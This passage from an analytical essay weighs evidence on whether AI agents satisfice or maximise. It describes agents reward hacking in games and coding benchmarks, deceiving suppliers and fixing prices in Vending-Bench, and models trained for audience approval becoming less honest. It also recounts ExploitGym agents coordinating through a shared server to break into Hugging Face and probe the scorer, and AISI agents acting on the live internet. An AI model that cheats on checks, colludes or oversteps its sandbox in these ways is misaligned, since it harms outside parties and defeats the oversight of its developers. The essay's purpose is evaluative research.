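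Whatever the cause, a test that ends after one game can miss behaviour that becomes routine by the tenth. But as with other reward hacking, we can't tell from the repetition whether the agent is a satisficer.

Roth and colleagues also varied the games' difficulty and the wording of the instructions. Most models hacked more as the games became harder, for example when Wordle allowed two guesses instead of six. Telling a model that another would replace it if it lost made little difference, though Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro hacked less under such threats. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues likewise found that describing a task as critical had a weak effect.

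### Do markets remove firms that satisfice?

A satisficer that stays mild for as long as it runs could still disappear if competitors outperform it. Since the mid-twentieth century, economists have debated whether this happens to firms.

Milton Friedman argued in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953) that a firm prospers and can expand if it comes close to maximising its returns, while other firms lose resources and can survive only with outside money. He concluded that economists may treat the surviving firms as maximisers, even if their managers never calculate a maximum. Armen Alchian had argued more cautiously in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950) that a firm survives if it makes a profit, whether through planning, imitation or luck. It has to do well compared with its actual competitors, and its results may still be far from the best possible.

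Sidney Winter's *Satisficing, Selection, and the Innovating Remnant* (1971) describes how satisficing firms could end up looking like maximisers. In Winter's account, a firm keeps its methods while its profits are satisfactory and looks for better methods when they are not. Suppose a firm buys 60 cans of drink a day for $1 each, sells them for $2 and is content with a daily profit of $50. It makes $60, so it doesn't look for a cheaper supplier. Then a rival finds a supplier that charges 60 cents, and the rival lowers its own price to $1.50. If the first firm matches this price, its profit falls to $30 and it starts to search. Once it finds the cheaper supplier too, it makes $54 a day and stops searching.

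The firm now runs its business as its rival does, although it has satisficed throughout. Competition changed its behaviour by pushing it below its standard, as a failing tool or a longer task can do to an AI agent. But this required some firm to look for a cheaper supplier while business was still good. Winter calls the firms that keep trying new methods the "innovating remnant". Without them, every firm could remain content with the old supplier.

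Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner challenge Friedman's conclusion more directly in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis* (1999). They study firms with uncertain earnings that fail when their cash runs out. A firm that maximises the value of what it pays its owners keeps only a limited reserve and pays out the rest, because the owners prefer money sooner. A run of losses eventually uses up the reserve, so the firm is certain to fail. A firm that pays out less can build up its reserve and has a chance of surviving forever. If enough firms of different kinds keep entering the market, nearly all of those that survive for a very long time will not have maximised profit.

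For example, suppose a firm starts with $3 million and each year gains $1 million with probability 0.6 or loses $1 million with probability 0.4. If it keeps all its earnings, its chance of ever running out of money is (0.4/0.6)³, or about 30%. If it pays out everything above $3 million, three bad years in a row will always ruin it. The chance of this in any given three years is 6.4%, but with unlimited time it is bound to happen.

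This result shows that whether satisficers survive depends on what the market selects for and what the firms are trying to maximise. It doesn't show that satisficers do survive, because a firm could also maximise its chance of survival. The same is true of AI systems. A model that settles for a modest profit may lose customers if they always switch to the model that earns the most, but it may last longer if they abandon a model after one serious breach of the law.

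AI developers can also train a model on the outcome of competition. That may replace its standard for what is good enough much faster than markets would by removing unsuccessful models.

### Training models to win an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two language models with about 8 billion parameters each, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to win customers, voters or readers. The models wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies and social media posts from news articles. For each of 1,024 training examples per task, the model wrote two texts, and GPT-4o mini simulated 20 people choosing between them. The researchers then trained the model to produce the text the majority preferred. In a second version, they also trained it to predict the reasons the simulated people gave.

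The trained models usually beat their original versions, but by small margins. A win rate of 50% would mean no improvement, and with the second method, Llama won 55.9% of comparisons in sales and Qwen won 57.5% on social media. Human readers also preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons.

Most kinds of harmful content became more common, although the instructions told the models to be truthful. GPT-4o labelled the texts, and people mostly agreed with it in a check of 100 labels. The relative increases sound larger than the absolute ones. False claims in Qwen's social media posts rose by 189%, from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts, while those in Llama's posts became less common. Misrepresentation in Qwen's sales pitches rose by 57% under the first method, from roughly nine to fifteen pitches in 1,024. Qwen barely won more sales comparisons after this training, so the extra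 misrepresentation did not noticeably help it win.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience whose members had only demographic details, such as age and income, instead of short biographies. The models' win rates improved by about as much or more, but the changes in harmful content were different:

| Type of content | Average change, audience with biographies | Average change, demographic audience |
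|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | +29.1% | +18.0% |
| Populist language in elections | +9.8% | +19.3% |
| False claims in elections | +25.4% | 0.0% |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour on social media | +22.1% | −5.7% |
| False claims on social media | +71.1% | +9.2% |

Only the rises in misrepresentation and populist language held up well with both audiences, and whether populist language counts as harm is debatable. The experiment therefore gives better support to a narrower claim, that training on audience approval can make a model less honest, than to El and Zou's conclusion that competitive success consistently brings this loss of honesty.

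During training, El and Zou had each text compete with another by the same model, and used the audience's choice as the proxy to optimise. The models did not face a competitor while writing. Other researchers have applied this kind of optimisation pressure with reward models. To find out whether competition has any further effect, El and Zou would have needed a comparison group trained on the same audience's ratings of single texts. Their results also leave open whether a finished model becomes less honest when its input includes evidence of a competitor.

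### Finished models with a rival

Roth and colleagues' games include eight for two players, such as Battleship and price negotiations. One planted file reveals the opponent's instructions, and at every turn the opponent sees whatever the agent has written in a second one. In a game about dividing $2, Gemini 3.1 Pro read that its opponent needed only 50 cents for the bus, then demanded $1.50.

Averaged over 12 models, agents read the opponent's instructions in 17.5% of three-game series and tried to influence the opponent through the other file in 3.8%. GLM-5.1 read the instructions in 60% of series, while five models never did. OpenAI's o3 used neither file, although it read the hidden solution in 29% of series of solo games.

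In three of the games, the researchers also told agents that their opponent was very weak, very capable or at the cutting edge. For most models, the description changed the hack rate by less than the margin of error. A rival's strength therefore seems to matter little, at least when the agent learns about it from a single sentence. The effect of having a rival at all remains unknown, because the solo games involve different tasks and hacks.

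In the original version of *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025), a vending machine simulation, language models ordered stock, set prices and paid daily fees over runs of more than 20 million tokens. Every model failed badly in some runs, for example because it forgot an order or misread a delivery schedule. These failures had no clear connection to when the model's context window filled up.

In *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs' newer version of its simulation, the agent runs a vending machine for a simulated year and is scored on the money it has at the end. The best model in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra, finished with an average of about $15,500. Current models can evidently pursue profit for much longer than the fund managers of 2024, but this doesn't show that they would stop at a target.

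In the competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location and can email one another. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives results for the same three models in both settings. Each model started with $500 and had to make as much money as it could, in six runs alone and four against the other two.

| Model | Average balance alone | Average balance against rivals | Difference |
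|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | −27% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | −25% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | −12% |

We would expect lower balances when three machines share the same customers, so we can't tell from the balances whether the agents tried harder. None of the three models colluded with its rivals, but all deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 invented price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 adopted a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. Agents also have suppliers in the solo version, so this kind of deception does not require a rival.

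Collusion requires a competitor, and several earlier models colluded when they had one. Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel to fix prices. According to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 was the only one of three models to propose fixing prices in the Arena, and it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations. It also planned to make a competitor depend on it for supplies. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a later competition in which GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price to Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 and soon sold below it. The article gives $11,182 as Opus 5's average in that competition, but Andon Labs' leaderboard lists this as its solo result.

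Having rivals therefore makes some kinds of misconduct possible, but models differ greatly in whether they engage in them. A model can also win without misconduct. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) relays a statement by OpenAI head Sam Altman that his company's model won with clean tactics while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and refused refunds. Altman has an obvious interest in this comparison, though he was citing Andon Labs' results.

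The newest three models did not collude, but this is only weak evidence of restraint. If they colluded in half of all games, a set of four games would still include no collusion about 6% of the time. They could also behave differently with other opponents, since a cartel needs at least two willing members.

Researchers could train one copy of a model on the profits it earns against rivals, train another on the profits it earns without them, and leave a third untrained. Testing all three with and without competitors would separate the effect of having a rival from the effect of being trained to win. A test for satisficing would also need different instructions, because an agent told to make as much money as it can has no point at which to stop. If the target were $5,000, a satisficer that had already earned it would have no need to join a cartel, but one with only $3,000 after a price war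 might join.

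## Comparing weaker and stronger models

Replacing a model with a more capable one might make an agent less mild even if its tasks, deadlines and rewards stay the same. To test this, researchers give the same tasks to models of different strength. Their results conflict. In simulations from 2022, larger networks exploited flawed rewards that smaller ones had not, while in a programming benchmark from 2026, stronger models came closer to doing what the specification required.

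### Larger networks and flawed rewards

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents by reinforcement learning in four simulations: road traffic, a city's response to COVID-19, insulin treatment for a patient with diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. The agents learned from nine flawed proxies for the true reward, which the researchers measured separately. They mainly varied the size of the agents' neural networks, by a factor of 100 to 10,000 depending on the simulation.

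Larger networks generally earned more proxy reward. For five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as the networks grew, and for four of those it dropped suddenly at a certain size. Pan and colleagues call such a drop a phase transition.

In one traffic simulation, the agent controls cars that join a highway from a ramp. The designers want short journeys, but the agent's reward is a proxy, the average speed of all cars. Smaller networks let their cars merge, which slowed the others slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp, so traffic on the highway never had to slow down.

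Suppose 20 cars are on the highway and one is waiting to join. If it merges, all 21 cars drive at 18 metres per second. If it stays stopped on the ramp, the others drive at 20, and the average speed is about 19. Over 1,800 metres, each journey takes 100 seconds if the car merges. If it doesn't, 20 drivers take 90 seconds, but if the last has already waited 1,000 seconds, the average is at least 133. The average journey time rises without limit as the car waits, while the average speed stays at about 19.

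A developer who tested only the smaller networks would have had little warning. Those agents were also trained to maximise speed, but they had not learned the best strategy for doing so. It isn't obvious why, since stopping a car looks easier than merging. In most of the simulations, the proxy also passed a common check, because it correlated strongly with the true reward even in agents that exploited it. In the merging example, the correlation was negative.

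Pan and colleagues tried to detect the bad strategies by comparing each agent's actions with those of a smaller, trusted network. Each detector did poorly in at least one case. In the merging example, one detector scored 52.7% on a measure where random guessing scores 50%.

A fall in true reward did not always mean that the agent had done something objectionable. In the COVID simulation, the proxy left out political costs. The larger network imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive care use and the average level of restrictions low. It lost true reward because strict rules are unpopular when few people are visibly ill, but some readers would call this the better policy. In the diabetes simulation, the larger network gave more insulin and reduced the patient's medical risk, but it lost true reward, which was based on the cost of treatment. At the paper's prices of $0.32 for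 a unit of insulin and $1,350 for an emergency visit, extra insulin saves money only if it prevents at least one visit for about every 4,200 extra units.

For the other four proxies, larger networks did no such damage. One of these proxies rewarded the Riverraid agent for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Larger networks steered better, survived longer and scored more points, although some agents exploited a bug that kept the plane from moving.

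Pan and colleagues also varied other things that make an agent more powerful:

- Longer training in Riverraid, with a proxy that put too little weight on smooth flying, first raised the true reward and then lowered it.
- Finer control over a car's acceleration left the proxy reward about the same but lowered the true reward.
- More COVID testing gave the agent better information, and the true reward fell slightly.

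The paper treats all of these as "optimization power", which combines the agent's capability with the pressure of training. Every agent learned from scratch to raise the proxy, and a larger network could learn a wider range of strategies. The experiments are therefore good evidence that a weak maximiser can look mild until it becomes able to exploit its reward. They provide little evidence about an agent that stops once it meets a set standard.

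### Programs that pass the tests their authors can see

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) compared language models on 30 programming tasks. The tasks range from a parser for a common data format, with a reference solution of about 1,500 lines, to an operating system kernel of about 110,000 lines. The agent receives a written specification and visible tests that each check one feature. Hidden tests check whether the features work together. In a database task, for example, the visible tests cover joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups separately, and a hidden test combines all three in one query.

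The measure is the difference between the two pass rates:

gap = visible pass rate − hidden pass rate

The specification requires everything the hidden tests check, and the reference solutions pass both sets of tests. Zhao and colleagues therefore treat a positive gap as a sign of reward hacking.

Nearly all the models passed almost all the visible tests, but the weaker ones did much worse on the hidden tests. The average gap between visible and hidden test results was smaller for models with higher scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, but even the strongest models had a gap. Greater capability seems to make agents more faithful to what the designer wanted here, the opposite of what happened in the traffic simulation.

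Gaps grew with program length. The 90th-percentile gap, which separates the worst tenth of runs from the rest, rose by 28 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the number of lines according to the abstract, or 27 according to the main text. The typical gap may not have grown as fast. Length accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). The largest gap was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for programs over 25,000.

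More search did not reliably narrow the gap between visible and hidden test scores. In these experiments, a search program has the agent write successive versions and chooses which to develop further. The typical gap stayed above zero throughout, and the largest gaps often grew as the search went on. In one run, the agent had to write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a machine can execute. It first wrote a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later it wrote a 2,900-line table that returned stored results for the visible test programs. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones, and the search program selected it. This selection is optimisation pressure from outside the model. The same model had written both versions, and a developer who stopped the search earlier would have received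 the real compiler.

### Is the gap reward hacking?

Cases like the table were rare. Most failing programs either handled each feature separately but could not combine them, or missed unusual cases. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the agent in the database example was not deliberately hacking. A programmer who lacks the skill to design a large system can produce the same gap while trying to follow the specification. This would explain why weaker models have larger gaps.

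The gap can also be zero for the worst programs. On the compiler task, it ranged from zero for programs that didn't work at all to 99 points for programs that used stored results. An agent can have a large gap only if it is skilled enough to pass the visible tests, and the gap closes again once it can pass the hidden tests too.

Zhao and colleagues also tested a compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision, with tests other than SpecBench's to guide its development. It passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. It passed more than 97% of the hidden tests that combined features in valid programs, and nearly all of its failures came from accepting invalid programs, such as one that declares the same variable twice. The tests used to develop it contained only valid programs. This is a real fault, but "reward hacking" is a poor description of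 it, because it could have arisen without the model or its supervisors taking a shortcut.

Another of their experiments comes closer to separating inability from indifference. They added visible tests that combined features, so that agents could see what the hidden tests would require. In the database task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9. The agents could evidently build more of the system than they had before, as would be expected if they had counted passing the visible tests as good enough. The task has only 11 hidden tests, though, so each is worth about nine points. In the compiler task, the extra tests made the gap 25 points larger, and in several others they changed little. In those tasks, the agents probably lacked the skill. The average gap therefore combines at least inability and indifference, which can change in opposite directions as models improve.

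An earlier study in the paper's appendix shows how much the ranking of models can depend on the task. In it, three leading models tried to speed up small programs for graphics chips and to improve algorithms for problems such as scheduling and packing. Zhao and colleagues counted a result as reward hacking if it improved the visible score but not performance on a more realistic test.

| Model | Graphics-chip programs | Algorithm problems |
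|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84.0% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 43.3% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 70.5% | 55.7% |

The order is exactly reversed, but the study used only ten algorithm problems, and the margins of error there are wide. Honest failure counts as hacking here too. For the chip programs, the realistic test was how fast a whole AI model trained. If a program takes up 1% of training time, doubling its speed shortens training by only 0.5%, which measurement noise could easily hide.

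The researchers also had the models review their own work for signs of hacking after each improvement in the visible score. Averaged over the three models, the rate fell from 78.5% to 59.1% for the chip programs but rose from 44.1% to 64.8% for the algorithm problems. The drop for the chip programs means that some of the original failures there probably did not come from inability.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

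A maximiser with the wrong goal should tend to fail in the same way each time, because it keeps choosing what it ranks highest. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema et al., 2026) tested whether language models' errors follow this pattern. The idea goes back to a post in which co-author Sohl-Dickstein (2023) pointed out that people are highly intelligent but still often behave inconsistently. Fears of a coherent maximiser assume that intelligent machines will behave more consistently than people do.

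Hägele and colleagues gave a model the same task at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the correct one. Variance is how much its results differ between attempts. The model's error incoherence is the share of its error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time and 1 if its mistakes cancel out on average.

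On a single software test, scored 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, an agent's error incoherence equals its pass rate. An agent that passes 90% of attempts has an average error of 0.1. Its average score is 0.1 below the correct one, so its squared bias is 0.01 and the remaining 0.09 is variance. Its error incoherence is 0.09/0.1 = 0.9. An agent that passes 10% of attempts has an average error of 0.9, a squared bias of 0.81 and the same variance of 0.09, so its error incoherence is 0.09/0.9 = 0.1.

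Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on multiple-choice questions, software repairs and questions about safety. Errors became less consistent the longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took. Part of the reason could be that models reason longer about harder questions, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. Errors were less consistent in the long attempts, although long and short attempts were correct about equally often.

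Model size had a less regular effect. The larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on questions of every difficulty. Their remaining errors were more consistent on easy questions and somewhat less consistent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As model size increased, bias fell much faster than variance. They infer that the models learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

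Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their blog post gives the example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the reactor melts down. If they are right, greater capability would not by itself turn a mild agent into a coherent maximiser, though the accidents could still be severe.

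Their conclusion comes from tasks with clear correct answers, where they believe the training objectives matched what people wanted. But where an objective is badly specified, they expect consistent errors to dominate as models become more capable. The two studies are compatible because the agent that blocked the ramp had a badly specified objective, and larger networks pursued that flawed proxy more effectively.

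Developers can also make a model's errors more consistent without retraining it. Averaging E answers divides the variance by E and leaves the bias unchanged. If a single answer has a squared bias of 0.1 and a variance of 0.3, its error incoherence is 0.75. Averaging 30 answers reduces the variance to 0.01 and the error incoherence to about 0.09. Averaging is harder for an agent whose actions can't be undone, but a company could have many copies vote on each important action.

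### Objections to the measure

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a post on LessWrong, objects that the measure captures only what share of a model's error is inconsistent, not how large the error is. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 makes very few errors, though almost all of them are inconsistent. These errors wouldn't stop it from pursuing a goal effectively. The software test above shows the same problem, since the agent that succeeds nine times out of ten counts as the less coherent of the two.

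The post also argues that the small models were biased because they lacked the ability to follow the algorithm, not because they were pursuing a different goal as a misaligned agent would. Their improvement with size is therefore weak evidence about whether more capable systems will want what their designers want. According to the post, the paper also overlooks agents that behave well only while being measured.

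A commenter adds that the best strategy is sometimes random. A perfect player of rock, paper, scissors varies its moves unpredictably, and the measure could count this as incoherence. The measure doesn't identify satisficers either. Two satisficers with the same standard can differ in whether they repeat their choices, because one that always considers options in the same order does and one that considers them in random order does not.

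*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers another possible explanation for the finding about longer reasoning. It suggests that a long chain of reasoning can justify more of the possible answers to a question than a short one can. The questions would then cause answers to vary more after long reasoning, whichever model was answering. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the finding but argues that the measure combines failures with different causes and remedies.

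Sohl-Dickstein apologised for careless wording in the blog post and revised it to say that intelligence and error incoherence have an inconsistent relationship. He defended the paper itself, arguing that an agent secretly pursuing its own goal would make consistent errors, and that the way errors change with scale in small systems is a better guide to future systems than thought experiments. The first argument holds only if the agent also pursues its goal while being measured. If it behaves well whenever it recognises a test, its measured error may be small and either consistent or incoherent.

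Sohl-Dickstein also notes that incoherence clearly rises with intelligence in two of the paper's three comparisons. One is the experiment with the small models. The other is a survey in which some people ranked animals, humans, organisations and AI models by intelligence and others ranked them by coherence. The survey records people's opinions, so it is weak evidence about how an AI system will behave.

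### Reward hacking in successive system cards

Developers often publish a system card with a new model, describing its capabilities and safety test results. Cards for successive models allow a fair comparison only where the developer repeated the same test. According to *Reward Hacking*, an independent summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026), the company gave this model and the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 the same kinds of impossible task. Some were programming problems, and others required the model to operate a computer through its screen. The tasks have no honest solution, so a model can only report failure or cheat.

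| Task and prompt | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Programming, no special prompt | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Programming, told not to hack | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Computer use, neutral prompt | 24.0% | 13.3% |
| Computer use, told not to hack | 31.6% | 3.8% |

The newer model hacked less in all four conditions. It also responded much more strongly to the instruction not to hack, while Opus 4.6 had hacked more in the computer tasks when given that instruction. The programming rates are all multiples of 2.5%, as they would be with 40 attempts per condition. If there were 40, the difference without a special prompt is three attempts and could easily be chance. The fall from 31.6% to 3.8% is harder to explain by chance.

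This comparison covers only two models from one company, and they differ in much more than capability. Anthropic may have trained the newer model harder against cheating, or the newer model may more often recognise that impossible tasks are tests. Still, the result shows that a more capable model doesn't necessarily hack more, even when honest work can't succeed.

Rates of reward hacking in training are harder to compare across model generations because the detection methods have changed. *Reward Hacking in Claude Code RL Training*, a digest of 13 Anthropic system cards, reports that the company began with an automated classifier for Claude Sonnet 3.7 in February 2025 and upgraded its monitoring with each generation. Suppose the true rate falls from 10% to 6% of training runs while the share of hacks that the monitor detects rises from 50% to 90%. The reported rate would then rise from 5%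 to 5.4%, even though the model hacks less often.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, published in July 2026, reports that monitoring of real use inside the company found the model occasionally trying to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, and more rarely trying to access a service illegitimately. These attempts occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, about as often as with Claude Mythos 5, and were aimed at finishing the user's task. The gap between this figure and the 37.5% for Mythos Preview isn't evidence of an enormous improvement, because most ordinary requests have an honest solution and give the model no reason to cheat. METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol can't be added to the series either, because it used its own set of tasks.

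### Why the studies disagree

The same willingness to cheat can produce opposite trends. Consider a satisficer that tries honest work first and cheats only if this fails. Let h be its chance of succeeding honestly, f its chance of finding an exploit, and w its willingness to use one it has found. If these are independent, then

exploit rate = (1 − h) × f × w

Greater capability raises both h and f. With w fixed at 0.5, three agents of different strength could have these rates:

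| Agent | h | f | Exploit rate, ordinary tasks | Exploit rate, impossible tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.2 | 0.1 | 4% | 5% |
| Middling | 0.4 | 0.6 | 18% | 30% |
| Strong | 0.9 | 0.95 | 4.8% | 47.5% |

On ordinary tasks, the cheating rate first rises with capability, because the agent learns to find exploits, and then falls, because it no longer needs them. On impossible tasks, where h is zero, the rate only rises. A researcher who compared the weak and middling agents would conclude that capability increases cheating, but one who compared the middling and strong agents on ordinary tasks would conclude the opposite.

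In the simulations of Pan and colleagues, being able to do the task honestly did not keep agents from exploiting the proxy, because the exploit earned more proxy reward than honest work and training selected whatever earned most. Each increase in an agent's ability to find exploits could therefore lower the true reward. Results on SpecBench depend heavily on honest ability, since a model that can build the whole system has little or no gap even if it is inclined to exploit the tests. Pan and colleagues also trained each agent directly on the flawed proxy, while Zhao and colleagues tested finished models that had already learned from many other tasks and from human preferences.

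No model can solve Anthropic's impossible tasks honestly, so stronger models can't have lower exploit rates on them just because they succeed honestly more often. Mythos Preview is unlikely to be worse than Opus 4.6 at finding exploits, so its lower exploit rates suggest that it was less willing to use them, at least in what it may have taken for a test. Other comparisons also indicate that willingness does not simply follow capability. Some models in Thaman's Reward Hacking Benchmark had similar success rates but very different exploit rates, and general ability hardly predicted which models in PropensityBench would use a forbidden tool under pressure.

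A strong agent's low exploit rate also depends on how hard its tasks are, and people tend to give more capable models harder tasks. If the strong agent's chance of honest success fell from 90% to 40%, its exploit rate would rise from 4.8% to 28.5% without any change in its willingness to cheat.

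## What evaluators and incidents show about frontier systems

The strongest models usually get the hardest tasks, so evaluators often see what these models do when honest work fails. These observations are harder to interpret than experiments because nobody set out to vary one condition and hold the rest fixed. In June 2026, METR found that a new OpenAI model cheated so often that its capability was hard to measure. In July, agents being tested at OpenAI broke into another company's systems, and agents being tested at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tried to deceive members of the public.

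### A model that cheated too often to measure

METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR counts it as cheating when a model improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy the task disallows. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits into its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness, the software that lets a model use tools and see the results.

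The estimate of the time horizon depends heavily on how METR scores the cheating:

| Cheating attempts count as | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Nothing, because METR discards them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that the tasks can measure |

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks of a certain length. It succeeds honestly in four, cheats in four and fails in two. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 67% if the evaluator discards the attempts that involved cheating, and 80% if cheating counts as success. The time horizon is the task length at which the success rate falls to 50%, so these tasks are longer than the model's time horizon under the first method and shorter under the other two.

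METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure underrates a model that could have done the same work honestly. Thaman found that agents succeeded almost as often after the environment became harder to exploit, but METR had no comparable second run of GPT-5.6 Sol. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR without data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. A strong inclination to cheat can therefore hide how capable a model is, which makes it harder to tell whether capability has changed its behaviour.

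METR judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. If so, greater capability alone is unlikely to explain why it cheated most. METR also cautions that harness prompts and exact task wording can affect how often a model cheats.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 cybersecurity tasks. In each task, an agent has to break into a program through a specified flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in separate sandboxes. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software from a shared internal server, and some discovered that they could leave messages for one another there.

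Two METR staff members and one researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining what happened next. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of these took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

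Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could solve as intended, because the specified flaw did not allow a break-in. According to OpenAI's technical report, no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among these 198. An unsolved task was therefore far more likely to come up there than a solved one:

(0.93/198) ÷ (0.07/700) ≈ 47 times as likely

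This fits the finding of Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues that agents take far more shortcuts when the official route is blocked. It is weaker evidence than their experiment, because an agent with an unsolvable task may also have worked for longer and so had more time to find the board. OpenAI found that agents allowed more reasoning were more likely to use the board. They could have become less willing to accept failure, or only had more opportunities to come across the board.

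### Did the agents do more than they needed to?

Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. OpenAI's scoring did not check how an agent had obtained its flag, so each agent could have submitted its flag and received full marks without attacking anyone.

But the agents did not know this. They had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and expected a second check, based on the record of their actions, to disqualify any flag they had not obtained through the specified flaw. By their own estimate, they were still below the pass mark, so even a satisficer would have kept looking.

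Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face more to find out how the scorer worked than to steal answers. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer in their written reasoning, and 89 showed an interest in solutions or records of earlier attempts. The scorer was the main motive for about 60, and solutions or records for about 30. GPT-5.6 Sol did the classification, and the investigators had little time to check it. OpenAI's report puts more weight on the search for solutions. An agent that wanted only to pass could have had either motive, and ExploitGym tasks offer no result better than a pass, so the incident can't show whether these agents would have stopped at a good enough result.

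One agent decided against going further. It had planned to test another way of fooling the scorer when it submitted its work, but removed the test before submitting. It reasoned that the new method would help only in the less than 5% of cases where its existing flag failed, while the risk of spoiling its own result might be more than 20%. Both a maximiser that weighs risks and a satisficer that already considered its flag good enough would make this choice.

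Other agents gave up their own chances of success to help the group. Some ran experiments that were likely to make them fail so that the remaining agents could learn more about the scorer. An agent that cares only about its own score, whether it satisfices or maximises, would have little reason to do this unless it thought its own task was already lost, as several did. An agent whose standard includes its peers' success would also keep working much longer, because it could solve its own task and still have hundreds of peers to help.

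The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, and a few held back at least partly. One refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Another kept using stolen credentials but avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines, and a third vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner. Wijk and colleagues found no agent that tried to alert a person. Possible harm to outsiders evidently influenced some of these agents, but it rarely stopped them from pursuing their goal.

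### Missing safeguards and missing comparisons

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the models as operating under reduced safeguards. OpenAI was testing their full capabilities, so it ran them without the classifiers that block dangerous cyber activity in its products. They also lacked the instructions and automatic review of risky actions that customers' agents have. In later experiments, OpenAI found that its production harness and instructions could make agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks.

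If this preliminary result holds up, a model can look mild in a product mainly because of the instructions and software around it. An evaluator who tested only the product might wrongly conclude that the model itself had a firm limit. Tests without safeguards can have the opposite problem and greatly overstate how often the same model misbehaves in ordinary use.

The number of participants does not give a rate either. The 700 participants would be 3.5% of the agents if OpenAI launched 20,000, and less than 1% if it launched 80,000. Wijk and colleagues studied only agents that had used the message board, so their study does not show how many of the others stayed within bounds. The server also held about 18.8 million entries that were not messages, and in a sample of these, more than 90% appeared to come from attempts to cheat on cyber tasks. Some of the agents that never used the board may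 have left such entries.

The 700 agents did not decide independently. Of the 533 that had been active on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined it, and some mentioned in their reasoning that others were already taking part. If the first few agents had failed to break in, the number that joined might have been close to zero.

### Ten runs at the UK AI Security Institute

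Two weeks later, AISI discovered a smaller incident in its own tests. AISI's *Incident Report* describes an evaluation in which agents had to find protected data in a simulated computer network. AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times. In ten runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet, and AISI counted 19 such actions:

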